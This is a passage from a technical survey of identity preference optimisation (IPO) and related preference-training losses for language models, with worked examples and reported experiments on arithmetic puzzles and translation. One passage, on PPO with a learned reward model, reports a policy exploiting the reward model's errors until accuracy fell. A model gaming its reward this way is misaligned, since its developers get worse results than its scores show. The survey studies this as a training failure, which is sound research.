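IPO gives each pair's log-ratio gap h a finite target, which solves the overfitting problem it was designed for. But h compares only two outputs, and a language model spreads its probability over a vast number of them. Very different policies, including bad ones, can therefore meet the same targets.

### Winner and loser can both lose probability

Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024), in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, point out that multiplying π(y_w) and π(y_l) by the same number leaves h unchanged. A policy could therefore make both answers a hundred times less likely, and shift the lost probability to answers that no judge had compared, without changing the DPO or IPO loss.

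Researchers call a fall in the winner's probability during preference training *likelihood displacement*. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* cites several reports that DPO can make both the winner and the loser less likely, and infers that the probability must be moving to outputs outside the dataset, which may be undesirable. These reports are about DPO, so they don't show how often IPO has the same effect in real models.

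The winner cannot lose probability if each output has its own parameter and training uses plain gradient descent. Each step then raises the winner's parameter, lowers the loser's by the same amount and leaves the other parameters unchanged. If π_ref gives the winner 0.3, the loser 0.3 and an uncompared output 0.4, training with IPO at τ = 1 changes these probabilities to 0.38, 0.23 and 0.39.

Shared weights can change this. Suppose training can adjust only one parameter, θ, which makes answers more formal:

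π(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(θ · f(y))

Let the formality f be 0 for the loser, 1 for the winner and 3 for the uncompared answer. Then h = θ, so IPO sets θ to 1/(2τ). Starting from the same reference probabilities, it produces these policies:

| τ | θ | Winner | Loser | Uncompared answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.00003 | 0.0000002 | 0.99997 |

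In every row, the loss is zero but the winner is less likely than it was at the start. The policy has learned to favour formality and has shifted probability to an answer more formal than any the judges saw.

IPO still has an advantage over DPO here, because a developer can limit the displacement by raising τ. DPO keeps increasing θ whatever the value of τ, so given enough training it always ends up with the uncompared answer. A developer using IPO still can't detect displacement from h or the loss, so they have to track the winners' own log-probabilities.

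### One target for slight and strong preferences

With one label per pair, IPO's target is 1/(2τ) whether the winner corrects a dangerous error or has slightly better punctuation. Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, argues that this exaggerates some preferences and suppresses others. IPO's target for τh, the quantity that DPO matches to the true score gap, is always 0.5, which corresponds to p = 0.62 under Bradley-Terry. The target is therefore larger than the true gap when p is below 0.62 and smaller when p is above it.

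For example, suppose the winner's true p is 0.55 in one pair and 0.99 in another, and each pair has a single label that favours the winner. IPO's target is 0.5/τ for both. With enough labels to measure p, the targets would be 0.05/τ and 0.49/τ, so most of the error is on the 0.55 pair.

The target is uniform because each pair has only one label. A network might recover some of the difference by averaging over similar pairs with conflicting labels, but the loss does not guarantee this.

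Rho's alternative, MADPO, first trains an ordinary reward model to estimate the score gap Δ between the recorded winner and loser. It then multiplies each pair's DPO loss by a weight:

loss = −w(Δ) · log σ(τh), where w(Δ) = σ(c · Δ)/σ(Δ)

The coefficient c is above 1 when the size of Δ is below a threshold m, equal to 1 at the threshold, and below 1 for larger gaps. If the reward model scores the recorded winner more than m below the loser, the label may be wrong, and MADPO sets the weight to 1 to keep the gradient from exploding.

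Suppose a pair has many labels and the reward model is accurate. Below the threshold, the weights change the label frequencies from σ(Δ) and σ(−Δ) to σ(cΔ) and σ(−cΔ), so the target for τh becomes cΔ. With Δ = 0.3 and c = 2, the target doubles from 0.3 to 0.6, as Rho intends.

Above the threshold, the safeguard nearly cancels the intended reduction. Labels for the better output get a lower weight, but the few labels against it keep a weight of 1. The target becomes log(σ(cΔ)/σ(−Δ)), which is at most log 2 (about 0.69) below Δ. For p = 0.99 and c = 0.5, the target falls from 4.60 to 4.51, whereas cΔ is 2.30.

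MADPO also leaves the original problem in place. If a pair's labels all agree, a positive weight changes how fast the loss falls as the gap grows, but the loss still has no minimum at any finite gap.

MADPO's measured gains are encouraging but come from one task, summarising Reddit posts. Rho trained a 7-billion-parameter model on this task and compared MADPO with DPO, IPO and β-DPO, which adjusts τ for each training batch. MADPO beat all three at every sampling temperature tested. Its net win rate over β-DPO, the strongest of the three, was about 5% at standard temperatures and 11.3% at the highest. Most of the improvement came from amplifying the close pairs, which fits the calculation above. MADPO also requires a separate reward model, which DPO and IPO were designed to avoid.

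### The right gap can leave the wrong ranking

As noted earlier, a policy can meet IPO's target exactly and still consider the loser more likely, if π_ref favours the loser by more than 1/(2τ) in log-probability. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* also gives a condition for success. Let c now stand for log(π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l)). If c is at least −1/(2τ), the policy is certain to rank the winner first once:

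(h − 1/(2τ))² ≤ (c + 1/(2τ))²

The inequality implies that h falls short of its target by at most c + 1/(2τ), so h is at least −c. The policy's own log-ratio, c + h, is therefore at least zero.

In the earlier example, where π_ref makes the loser 1,000 times as likely as the winner, c is −6.91:

| τ | Target for h | More likely output when the loss is zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | Loser, by a factor of 607 |
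| 0.1 | 5 | Loser, by a factor of 6.7 |
| 0.05 | 10 | Winner, by a factor of 22 |

The developer would have to lower τ below 0.072 to correct this pair, which would loosen the constraint on every other pair too.

Such imbalances can come from answer length, even when π_ref doesn't prefer bad answers. The probability of an answer is a product over its tokens, so longer answers are usually less likely, and preferred answers tend to be longer. If tokens have an average log-probability of −1, a winner that is 20 tokens longer than the loser starts with c = −20. At τ = 0.1, reaching IPO's target of 5 would remove only a quarter of that difference.

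DPO has no such limit on a unanimous pair, because it keeps widening the gap until the ranking is right. In practice, training usually stops too soon for that. In the paper's experiment with a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on dialogue preferences, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrongly ranked training pairs when validation loss was lowest. The result for IPO is purely mathematical, since the experiments tested DPO.

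One remedy in the paper gives each pair its own margin, large enough to overcome the reference policy's bias. For the pair in the table, h would have to exceed 6.91, so this remedy removes the tight limit on h that a larger τ is meant to impose.

Correcting every ranking may not be useful. Both answers in a pair may be so rare that the model never produces either, and the paper does not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. In its results, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in DPO training, but later the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising. A wrong ranking matters more when a developer uses the model's probabilities to choose between fixed answers.

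### Outputs that the data do not cover

Azar and colleagues' proof that the IPO loss has a single minimum requires μ and π_ref to cover the same outputs. Three outputs are enough to show why. Let π_ref give each a probability of 1/3, let μ produce only y₁ and y₂, and let y₁ always win. At τ = 1, the loss requires y₁ to be exp(0.5), or 1.65, times as likely as y₂, and y₃ can have any probability:

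| y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | IPO loss | KL divergence from π_ref |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.616 | 0.374 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.39 |
| 0.415 | 0.252 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.990 | 0 | 1.04 |

These are three of infinitely many solutions. In the last row, the divergence exceeds 1/τ, the upper limit on the divergence of the best policy under IPO's original objective. Raising τ to 10 lowers that limit to 0.1, but a policy that gives y₃ a probability of 0.99 can still reach zero loss with a divergence of 1.04. The KL penalty can therefore fail to keep the policy close to the reference under IPO too, though for a different reason than under DPO.

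If a prompt has V possible outputs and one recorded pair, the loss fixes one relation between their probabilities and leaves V − 2 degrees of freedom. Jiang and colleagues say there are almost always too few constraints. A language model gives some probability to nearly every text, so μ may cover every output in principle, but a dataset contains only a few draws from it.

Which solution a developer gets depends on how training proceeds. A run that starts at π_ref and uses a separate parameter for each response would finish near the middle row, because the loss has no gradient for y₃'s parameter. With shared weights, training can push probability towards y₃, as in the formality example.

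The choice of μ can affect which output IPO favours even when μ covers every output, as in an earlier example. Chen, He and colleagues prove that, for any number of outputs above two, there are consistently ordered preferences for which IPO can rank the best output in any place except last, depending on μ. For some ordered preferences, no μ that covers every output makes IPO rank all the outputs correctly.

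The earlier result showed that IPO can separate the best outputs more widely when μ favours the top of the ranking, and it applies in a common situation. Suppose preferences follow Bradley-Terry, K answers are possible, and H good ones score at least δ above the rest, where δ exceeds 2.08. The result then holds among the good answers if the scores of any two of them differ by at least 8(H/K + exp(−δ)). With five good answers among 10,000 and δ = 10, the required difference is only 0.0044. A dataset of better answers therefore helps IPO separate the best answers from the other good ones, but it also reduces diversity.

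### Repeated retraining

Developers often train a model, generate new answers with it, collect preferences on those answers and train again. Chen, He and colleagues model this by solving the IPO problem exactly in each round t. A share α of the current policy goes into the next reference policy, and a share λ of the comparison data comes from the current policy:

π_ref,t is proportional to π_t^α · π_ref^(1−α)

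μ_t = λ · π_t + (1 − λ) · π_0

π_(t+1)(y) is proportional to π_ref,t(y) · exp(W_t(y)/τ)

Here π_0 is a fixed source of other answers, and W_t(y) is the win rate of y against μ_t. With α = 0, the reference policy never changes, while with α = 1, each round uses the previous policy as its reference.

Take two outputs, a uniform original reference and p = 0.8. The win rates always differ by 0.3, so each round adds 0.3/τ to the log-odds of the better output, on top of whatever the new reference policy carries over. After many rounds, the log-odds settle at 0.3/(τ(1 − α)):

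| α | Final probability of the better output, τ = 1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 1 |

In this example, updating the reference has the same final effect as lowering the penalty from τ to τ(1 − α). With α = 1, the effective penalty is zero, so a larger τ only slows the movement. At τ = 1, the better output reaches a probability of 0.95 after ten rounds and 0.998 after twenty. At τ = 10, reaching the same probabilities takes ten times as many rounds. A developer who chose IPO so that τ would limit movement from the original model can lose that limit by replacing the reference policy after each round.

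Chen, He and colleagues prove the same pattern for any number of outputs when preferences grow steadily stronger along a ranking. With α = 1, all the probability ends up on the top output. With α below 1, the policy stays somewhat spread out but becomes more concentrated as λ/(τ(1 − α)) grows. Starting from a more diverse reference policy does not prevent this.

Cyclic preferences lead to a different failure. Suppose, as in the earlier cycle, that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A with probability 0.8 each, with τ = 0.1, a fixed uniform reference (α = 0) and new data only from the current policy (λ = 1). A policy that always gives A will give C 95% of the time after one round of retraining, because C beats A. It will give B 93% of the time after the second round and A 91% of the time after the third. The uniform policy is the equilibrium of this process, but retraining doesn't converge to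 it.

For a cycle in which each output wins with probability 0.5 + a, the uniform policy is unstable if:

α² + a²λ²/(3τ²) > 1

A separate theorem gives a condition for stability that holds for all preferences. Let N be the spectral norm (the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector) of the table of preference probabilities after subtracting 0.5 from each entry. Retraining reaches the same policy from any starting point if:

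α + λN/(2τ) < 1

In the example N is 0.52, which gives these limits for λ = 1:

| α | Uniform policy unstable if τ is below | Sure to settle if τ is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 2.60 |
| 1 | Any τ | No τ |

A developer can stabilise the process by raising τ, mixing in more data from other sources or keeping the reference closer to the original model. The formula is hard to use for language models because N can grow in proportion to the number of possible outputs, and the required τ grows with N.

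Chen, He and colleagues tested this on HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people scored answers on several qualities. They built small preference tables of four answers each, comparing every pair on a randomly chosen quality. They then ran the formula for 3,000 rounds on 118 tables with cycles and 4,924 with a steady ranking, without training a language model. Raising α or λ/τ increased oscillation in the tables with cycles and concentration in those with a steady ranking. Their analysis of DPO leads to the same qualitative conclusions, so neither failure is specific to IPO.

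Online IPO gives better coverage of what the model produces. It updates the policy in small steps instead of solving each round completely, so these results do not show that it will oscillate.

### Keeping what the reference policy already does well

A reference policy may be excellent on some prompts and poor on others. Hu and colleagues prove that a broad class of losses, including DPO and IPO, cannot improve the policy on the poor prompts without making it worse on the good ones. The class contains losses that depend on how the ratio π/π_ref differs between the preferred and rejected responses, and that never rise and then fall as this difference increases.

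*Explicit Preference Optimization*, a 2025 paper with some of the same authors, explains the result more simply. Whenever π equals π_ref, h is zero, so the loss is the same whether or not π_ref is already good. For nearly any set of labels, both DPO and IPO can lower this loss by moving h away from zero, so they move away from good reference policies as well as bad ones.

The 2024 paper calls a policy "good" to the extent that it reproduces the spread of human preferences, so if 80% of people prefer y₁ to y₂, the ideal policy gives y₁ 80% of the time. A developer who wants the highest win rate would not mind if that rose to 94%. The exact RLHF solution also exaggerates preferences in this way, so the criticism applies to maximising a reward with a KL penalty in general, including IPO.

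Hu and colleagues propose a loss called TYPO, for "tame your preference optimization", which keeps the two aims apart:

loss(π) = average of log(1 + π(y_l)/π(y_w)) − τ · average of log π(y) over outputs y from π_ref

The first term is lowest when the policy's own odds match the judges' preferences. It does not involve π_ref, so it does not push the policy to change odds that already match. The second term is lowest when π equals π_ref. It is a KL penalty in the opposite direction from the usual one. It is averaged over outputs from π_ref instead of π, so training can use unlabelled outputs.

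Suppose two prompts each have two outputs and many labels, with p = 0.8 for the better output. The reference policy gives that output with probability 0.8 on the first prompt and 0.5 on the second. For TYPO, the best probability is (p + τ · π_ref(y₁))/(1 + τ), which gives:

| Method | τ | First prompt (already right) | Second prompt (needs improvement) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
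| DPO | 10 | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| IPO | 0.22 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| IPO | 1 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| TYPO | 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| TYPO | 1 | 0.80 | 0.65 |

DPO and IPO can correct the second prompt completely, but only by moving the first to 0.94. TYPO does not change the first prompt at any τ.

Its second term also gives a single solution in the earlier three-output case, where IPO had infinitely many. With the same data and τ = 1, TYPO assigns probability 0.53 to y₁, 0.13 to y₂ and exactly 1/3 to the output that nobody compared. The probability of y₂ stays above zero even though y₁ always wins, because the penalty grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

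The preservation result relies on knowing p. If the first prompt has only one label, TYPO at τ = 1 moves the probability of the better output from 0.80 to 0.90 when the label is right and to 0.40 when it is wrong. The average over many such prompts is still 0.80, but the probability for each prompt has changed. Shared weights may average out some of these errors, as they may for IPO.

Jiang and colleagues propose a similar remedy, Maximum Preference Optimization (MPO). It rewards the policy for the winner's share of the pair's combined probability, π(y_w)/(π(y_w) + π(y_l)), and adds a separate term to keep the reference policy's training data likely. The winner's share cannot exceed 1, so a certain preference offers only a limited gain, as with IPO's win rate. MPO needs no copy of the reference policy in memory, but it needs the data used to train that policy.

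Hu and colleagues confirmed their theory on small problems. In one, the ideal probabilities of three outputs were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the penalty was almost zero. TYPO came close to these probabilities, while DPO and IPO put all the probability on the first output. In another test, the reference model did well on one prompt and poorly on a second, and only TYPO preserved performance on the first while improving it on the second. The 2025 paper develops several such objectives, called EXPO, and reports higher win rates than DPO-based methods on real preference data.

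## How IPO performs in language models

The theory treats an output as one item with one probability. But a language model writes text token by token, so the log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, with more terms for a longer answer. IPO's target for the log-ratio gap h is 1/(2τ) whatever the length, so developers have to decide whether to apply it to the sum or to an average over tokens. Two experiments that both report IPO at τ = 0.1 may have trained very different policies if one used the sum and the other the average.

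### Summing or averaging over tokens

Suppose both answers in a pair have the same length and τ = 0.1, so the target is 5. The table shows the total log-ratio gap that each version requires, and how much each of the tokens in the two answers must contribute on average:

| Tokens in each answer | Summed: total gap | Summed: per token | Averaged: total gap | Averaged: per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
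| 10 | 5 | 0.25 | 50 | 2.5 |
| 200 | 5 | 0.0125 | 1,000 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.0025 | 5,000 | 2.5 |

When IPO sums log-probabilities over tokens, a pair of long answers can meet its target after a tiny change to each token's probability, while a pair of short answers needs a much larger one. Averaging over tokens removes this difference but requires a much larger total gap at the same τ. For answers of length L, averaging at τ sets the same total gap as summing at τ/L. To match summed IPO at τ = 0.1 on 200-token answers, a developer who averages would have to set τ to 20.

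Most models cannot reach an averaged target of 5 without damage. An average log-probability cannot rise above zero. If the reference policy gives the winner an average of −0.5 per token, the winner can contribute at most 0.5 to the gap, so the loser's average must fall by at least 4.5. That makes the loser's tokens about 90 times less likely on average.

Training is likely to stop long before then. When the averaged gap has reached 0.1, IPO still pushes it upwards with 98% of the initial strength. The loss is then almost linear, so where the policy ends up depends on the learning rate and the number of steps, and hardly at all on the finite target that IPO uses to prevent overfitting when preferences are certain.

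Averaging also changes the best policy. If L(y) is the length of output y and W(y) is its win rate, the policy that meets every averaged target is:

π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(L(y) · (W(y)/τ − c))

The constant c makes the probabilities add up to one. An output becomes more likely if its win rate is above cτ and less likely if it is below, and the change grows exponentially with length. If W(y)/τ − c is 0.01, a 100-token output becomes 2.7 times as likely and a 500-token output 148 times as likely. This policy no longer maximises the win rate minus the KL penalty, so IPO's guarantees do not apply to it.

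Many developers train language models with TRL, an open-source library from the company Hugging Face. The March 2026 version of its manual page, *DPO Trainer*, says that IPO averages the log-likelihoods of an answer's tokens, while DPO sums them. It attributes the averaging to the IPO paper, but Azar and colleagues' derivation uses the probability of the whole output, which corresponds to a sum.

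TRL's implementation of IPO has changed over time. According to Argilla's *RLHF and alternatives*, an introductory article from March 2024, IPO users had to install the library's development version because of a discrepancy. IPO results from around that time are hard to compare unless they state which version of TRL produced them.

Whether the code sums or averages token log-probabilities could reverse the result of a comparison. *Comparing Preference Alignment Algorithms*, a set of training scripts built on TRL, runs DPO, IPO and KTO (a third preference method) at ten values of τ (0.01, and 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1). It does this for two models, one trained on UltraFeedback and the other on preferences derived from OpenOrca. At τ = 0.9, IPO's target is 0.56. If the code sums, the policy meets this target once the odds of the winner against the loser have risen by a factor of 1.7, so it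 would stay very close to the reference policy. If the code averages, the same target means a total gap of 111 on 200-token answers, and the policy would move as far as the training run allowed.

The scripts' documentation also says τ = 0.01 can work well in some configurations. For averaged IPO, that value sets a target of 50 per token, which is too large to meaningfully constrain any language model.

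By August 2026, Hugging Face's manual still listed IPO but no longer mentioned averaging. It had also added a version of the DPO loss that divides by the number of tokens to counter a length-related bias. Averaged IPO differs from ordinary DPO in both the shape of the loss and the treatment of length, so comparing it with this normalised DPO instead would isolate the effect of the loss's shape.

### A test with arithmetic puzzles

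Puzzles with a checkable answer are a natural test of the theory because the labels come from a fixed rule rather than from judges who might disagree. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *(N, K)-Puzzle*, asked a small language model to combine N whole numbers between 1 and 13 using arithmetic operations to reach a target K. For the numbers 2, 3, 4 and 6 and the target 24, a correct answer is 4 + 6 = 10, 10 − 2 = 8, 8 × 3 = 24.

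The model had 124 million parameters and the same architecture as the 2019 language model GPT-2. Zhang and colleagues first taught it the format and then the task, by having it imitate correct solutions. It then solved 43.5% of new puzzles of the kinds it had practised, and 8.8% of puzzles with two combinations of N and K that it had never seen, (3, 18) and (4, 27).

For preference training, Zhang and colleagues sampled answers from this model and kept the wrong ones as losers. Each winner was a correct solution from the imitation data. This gave 86,000 pairs, and training went through them twice in batches of 128, or about 1,340 steps. They trained with DPO and IPO at several values of τ and plotted each run's accuracy.

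DPO needed a large τ to stay stable and keep its accuracy on held-out puzzles of familiar kinds. Even at its best setting, it did no better than the starting model on unfamiliar kinds. IPO's accuracy changed little across the values of τ, and according to the text, it beat the starting model on both kinds of puzzle. But according to the graph's caption, neither method improved generalisation, and according to the conclusion, generalisation to unfamiliar puzzles was limited. These statements are compatible only if IPO's gain on unfamiliar puzzles was small.

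Zhang and colleagues attribute IPO's steadiness to its stronger regularisation. They may be right, because IPO keeps the policy closer to the reference than DPO does at the same τ. Testing both methods over the same range of τ therefore favours IPO if the range is too low for DPO. But IPO's results could also be steady because τ makes no difference to the policy, which is the failure IPO is supposed to prevent. Zhang and colleagues would have had to measure how far each policy moved from the reference to rule this out.

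DPO's results did depend on τ, even though every label was certain. The complete failure described by Azar and colleagues, in which τ has no effect, did not occur in these runs, probably because they ended too early. It also did not occur in the DPO translation runs described earlier, from *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*.

The data also depart from the assumptions behind IPO in two ways. Winners and losers came from different sources, which breaks the symmetry that lets a single label represent a difference in win rates. The losers varied in quality. The scoring rule gave 1 for a correct solution, 0.1 for valid working that missed the target and 0 for anything else, but IPO used the same target margin whether the loser scored 0.1 or 0.

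Zhang and colleagues also trained a separate reward model on sampled answers, and its results suggest that the choice between DPO and IPO was not the main obstacle to generalisation. To test the reward model, they had the starting model write several answers to each puzzle and used the reward model to pick one:

| Puzzles | Answers per puzzle | Solved, reward model picks | Solved, exact checker picks |
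|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds | 5 | 60.0% | 61.9% |
| Unfamiliar kinds | 5 | 10.5% | 14.4% |
| Unfamiliar kinds | 20 | 12.7% | 26.9% |

The reward model was almost as good as the exact checker on familiar kinds of puzzle. When choosing from 20 answers to an unfamiliar puzzle, however, it picked a correct one less than half as often as the checker did. It had learned to recognise correct solutions from its training data, but this transferred poorly to unfamiliar puzzles. A different loss for the policy would not add the information the reward model lacked about those puzzles.

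Reinforcement learning with this reward model also worked poorly. With PPO, accuracy rose for about 2,500 steps and then fell below its starting level, because the policy had begun to write answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. When the exact checker provided the reward instead, accuracy kept rising on both kinds of puzzle. Zhang and colleagues ran PPO without a KL penalty because they had found no useful strength for it. A strong penalty stopped the model from learning, and a weak one did not prevent the decline. A finite reward therefore did not guarantee a useful trade-off between reward and penalty.

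Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a model this small may behave differently from a large one. The choice of loss has made less difference in larger models, for example in Tang and colleagues' summarisation experiments.

### Translation from post-edits

Professional translators often correct a machine's draft instead of starting from scratch. The corrected version, or *post-edit*, should be better than the draft because the translator's changes were meant to improve it. Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024), in *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*, treated each post-edit as the winner and the draft as the loser. They said they chose IPO over DPO because these preferences are deterministic.

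They trained Tower-Base, a multilingual language model, on 7,000 English sentences with German translations from Wikipedia articles and 9,290 with Russian translations from Microsoft's work on localising Office. All the IPO runs used τ = 0.1. Berger and colleagues compared five kinds of training:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which teaches the model to imitate the post-edits and ignores the drafts.
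- IPO alone.
- IPO plus an SFT term that raises the probability of the post-edit, a combination they call dCPO.
- SFT followed by IPO.
- SFT followed by dCPO.

The scores below come from XCOMET-XXL, a neural network that rates translations out of 100, here without access to a reference translation:

| Translation | English to German | English to Russian |
|---|---|---|
| Machine drafts in the data | 94.47 | 91.35 |
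| Post-edits in the data | 97.01 | 93.78 |
| Tower-Base before training | 94.75 | 65.07 |
| SFT | 97.01 | 93.55 |
| IPO | 97.18 | 72.90 |
| dCPO | 97.51 | 93.73 |
| SFT, then IPO | 97.48 | 94.40 |
| SFT, then dCPO | 97.57 | 94.76 |

Adding IPO after SFT improved the score by 0.47 points for German and 0.85 for Russian, both statistically significant gains. In each language, the resulting translations also scored significantly higher than the professional post-edits. This does not prove they were better, because the scores came from an automatic metric, and Berger and colleagues used a smaller model from the same family to decide when to stop training. IPO after SFT also scored better than SFT alone on MetricX, a metric from another family.

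IPO alone did about as well as SFT for German but failed for Russian. Before training, Tower-Base often translated the English instructions into Russian instead of the sentence it was supposed to translate. IPO rewards only the difference between a post-edit and a draft, which are both proper translations of the source sentence, so it did little to stop the model from translating the instructions.

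IPO also had less usable data. Translators had left 5,263 of the 9,290 Russian drafts unchanged. In these pairs the winner and loser are identical, so h is zero for every policy and the IPO loss has no gradient. IPO therefore learned from only 4,027 pairs, while SFT learned from all 9,290. In the German data, only 448 of the 7,000 drafts were unchanged.

The experiments show that a draft is useful as a negative example after the model has learned to imitate post-edits. They did not include DPO, which might have produced the same gain, so they don't isolate the effect of the IPO loss.

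Berger and colleagues' measurements suggest that DPO and IPO would have differed only modestly. On the German training pairs, the average log-probability per token was 0.038 higher for post-edits than for drafts before training and 0.120 higher after IPO, so the log-ratio gap grew by about 0.082 per token. The loss in the paper uses the probability of the whole sequence, which makes the total gap roughly 2.5 for a 30-token sentence, half of the target of 5. At that gap, DPO with the same τ would still push the gap wider with 88% of its initial strength, while IPO's push would have dropped to half. Both methods would be far below the extreme gaps at which labels that are certain cancel the KL penalty.

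Training also stopped when translation quality stopped improving, which limits overfitting under any loss. Training with SFT followed by IPO stopped after only two epochs. Deterministic preferences raise concerns about DPO's behaviour in the limit, but these runs ended far from that limit.

Even on the training data, the model was a long way from fitting every label. Berger and colleagues counted how often it gave the post-edit a higher average log-probability than the draft in the German pairs:

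| Model | Training pairs | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Tower-Base before training | 55.1% | 57.8% |
| SFT | 57.9% | 61.7% |
| IPO | 65.2% | 68.3% |
| SFT, then IPO | 67.5% | 69.9% |

After IPO, the model still gave the draft the higher probability in about a third of the training pairs. Scores were slightly higher on test pairs than on training pairs, so there is no sign of overfitting in the usual sense either.

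IPO showed the likelihood displacement that the theory allows. On the German data, it made both the post-edits and the drafts less likely than before training, with the drafts falling further. Berger and colleagues offer two explanations. Because the two translations share most of their words, lowering the draft's probability may also lower the post-edit's. Alternatively, the model may have to move probability to other outputs to widen the gap between the two. Starting from SFT avoided the problem for German. The post-edits became more likely than under the untrained model, while the drafts' probability stayed close to its original level or fell.

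The fixed target also requires larger changes per token when the two translations share an opening, because the shared tokens contribute equally to both log-probabilities and cancel out of h. Suppose two translations have 30 tokens each and the target is 5. If they differ from the first word, each of the 60 tokens has to contribute 0.083 on average. If they differ only by a small correction in the last three tokens, each of the six remaining tokens has to contribute 0.83 on average. For this reason, Berger and colleagues suggest that a single target for all pairs may not be the best choice.

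### Drawing new pairs during training

All these experiments used a fixed set of pairs. In Calandriello and colleagues' online IPO, the current policy instead generates both answers and a trained preference model compares them. Each training step then reduces the IPO loss on the new pair, treating the two answers as fixed data.

Online sampling reduces overfitting even for DPO, at least when τ is small. If two outputs start equally likely and y₁ always wins, y₂ becomes rare during training. The policy then seldom draws both outputs for the same comparison, and a pair of identical outputs has no effect. Under the same assumptions as the earlier gradient calculation, with τ = 0.1 and 10,000 units of training time, DPO's log-ratio gap reaches 46 on fixed pairs but 6.6 on newly drawn ones. IPO's gap settles at 5, so in this example the choice between DPO and IPO matters much less than the choice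 between fixed and newly drawn pairs.

Online sampling doesn't restore the effect of a strong penalty, though. At τ = 10, after the same training time, DPO gives y₁ a probability of 0.80 with fixed pairs and 0.78 with new ones, while IPO gives it 0.51. With a penalty this strong, y₂ never becomes rare enough to slow DPO down much.

For IPO, the main benefit is that outputs are compared with better alternatives. If training converges, it reaches the Nash equilibrium described earlier, where each output's score is its win rate against the final policy.

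Calandriello and colleagues also proposed a version called IPO-MD, which draws both answers from a mixture m of the current policy and the reference policy:

m(y) is proportional to π(y)^(1−a) · π_ref(y)^a

MD stands for mirror descent, an optimisation method, and a is the weight on the reference policy. Setting a = 0 gives online IPO. When a = 1, every answer comes from π_ref and the policy has the same target as offline IPO with μ = π_ref.

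To see what the mixture does, take the earlier example in which A beats B with probability 0.8 and both always beat C. The reference policy gives C 90% of the time and A and B 5% each, like a starting model that rarely writes a good answer. At τ = 0.1, the three settings lead to these policies:

| Weight a on π_ref | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (pairs from π_ref) | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 (IPO-MD) | 0.79 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
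| 0 (online IPO) | 0.86 | 0.06 | 0.09 |

As before, pairs sampled from π_ref barely separate A from B, because both are mostly compared with C. With online sampling, A and B are mostly compared with each other. IPO-MD falls between these two cases for A and B.

The usual evaluation, which compares each policy with the reference policy, could fail to show this improvement. The policy trained on the reference policy's answers wins 92.4% of these comparisons and the online policy wins 91.8%, but the online policy wins 58% of direct comparisons between the two. Once a model beats the reference policy nearly every time, a higher win rate against it is no longer a good measure of progress.

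The mixture in IPO-MD also has a simple relation to online IPO. When training settles, π(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(W_m(y)/τ), where W_m(y) is the win rate against m. Substituting this into the definition of m gives:

m(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp((1 − a) · W_m(y)/τ)

This is the equilibrium condition for online IPO with a stronger penalty, τ/(1 − a). With a = 0.5, the mixture is the equilibrium at twice the original τ. The trained policy is the best response, at the original τ, to this mixture, which is closer to the reference policy than the trained policy is. The trained policy is generally not an equilibrium at either penalty.

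Online methods need more compute because the model has to generate text throughout training, and they also depend on the preference model. An offline dataset contains judgements of the answers it compares, but online training can move the policy towards answers that no person has judged, where the preference model has to extrapolate. In the PPO runs on arithmetic puzzles, accuracy fell below its starting level as the policy exploited the reward model's errors. IPO limits how much the policy can gain from an answer that the preference model wrongly rates as certain to win, but the policy still moves towards that answer.

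### Current use

DPO is much more common than IPO in well-known models. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists several that used DPO or a variant, starting with Zephyr-β in October 2023 and including Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 2 and 3, and Nemotron 4 340B. The list groups DPO with its variants, so it is not evidence that any of these developers chose IPO.

Rafailov and colleagues released DPO in May 2023, but according to Lambert, developers took until about the autumn to find suitable data and settings, above all surprisingly low learning rates. A low learning rate has much the same effect as stopping early. Early in training on a single unanimous pair, a rate ten times lower gives a DPO log-ratio gap about ten times smaller after the same number of steps. Developers who found these settings by trial and error may have avoided the extreme gaps caused by overfitting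 without changing the loss.

Attention has since moved towards reinforcement learning. In *Lecture 6* of a course based on the book, Lambert compares the excitement over new versions of DPO in 2024 with that over reinforcement learning methods in 2025. Pairwise training remains widely available. In August 2026, TRL's DPO trainer offered more than a dozen losses, including IPO, with the original DPO loss as the default.

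## Evidence from images, speech, molecules and control

IPO's derivation requires only a policy that assigns probabilities to outputs and judges who prefer one output to another, so it should apply to pictures, speech, molecules and robot movements as much as to text. Experiments in these fields address three questions: how well IPO works, whether Bradley-Terry methods such as DPO fail when labels are certain, and whether other objectives with a limited gain avoid that failure. There is much less evidence on the first question than on the other two.

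The abbreviation "IPO" also has other meanings in the literature. In *IPO: Your Language Model is Secretly a Preference Classifier* (2025), it stands for implicit preference optimisation, which gets preference labels from a language model's own likelihoods and then trains with DPO. Other researchers use it for iterative preference optimisation, including a method for generating video, and for intent-driven preference optimisation. Readers can recognise the method of Azar and colleagues by its squared loss with a target of 1/(2τ).

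### Replacing log-probabilities with denoising errors

Most image generators are *diffusion models*, which start from random noise and remove it in many small steps. To train one, developers mix random noise ε into a real image x, by an amount that depends on a randomly chosen step t, and the network learns to predict the noise. Its squared error is:

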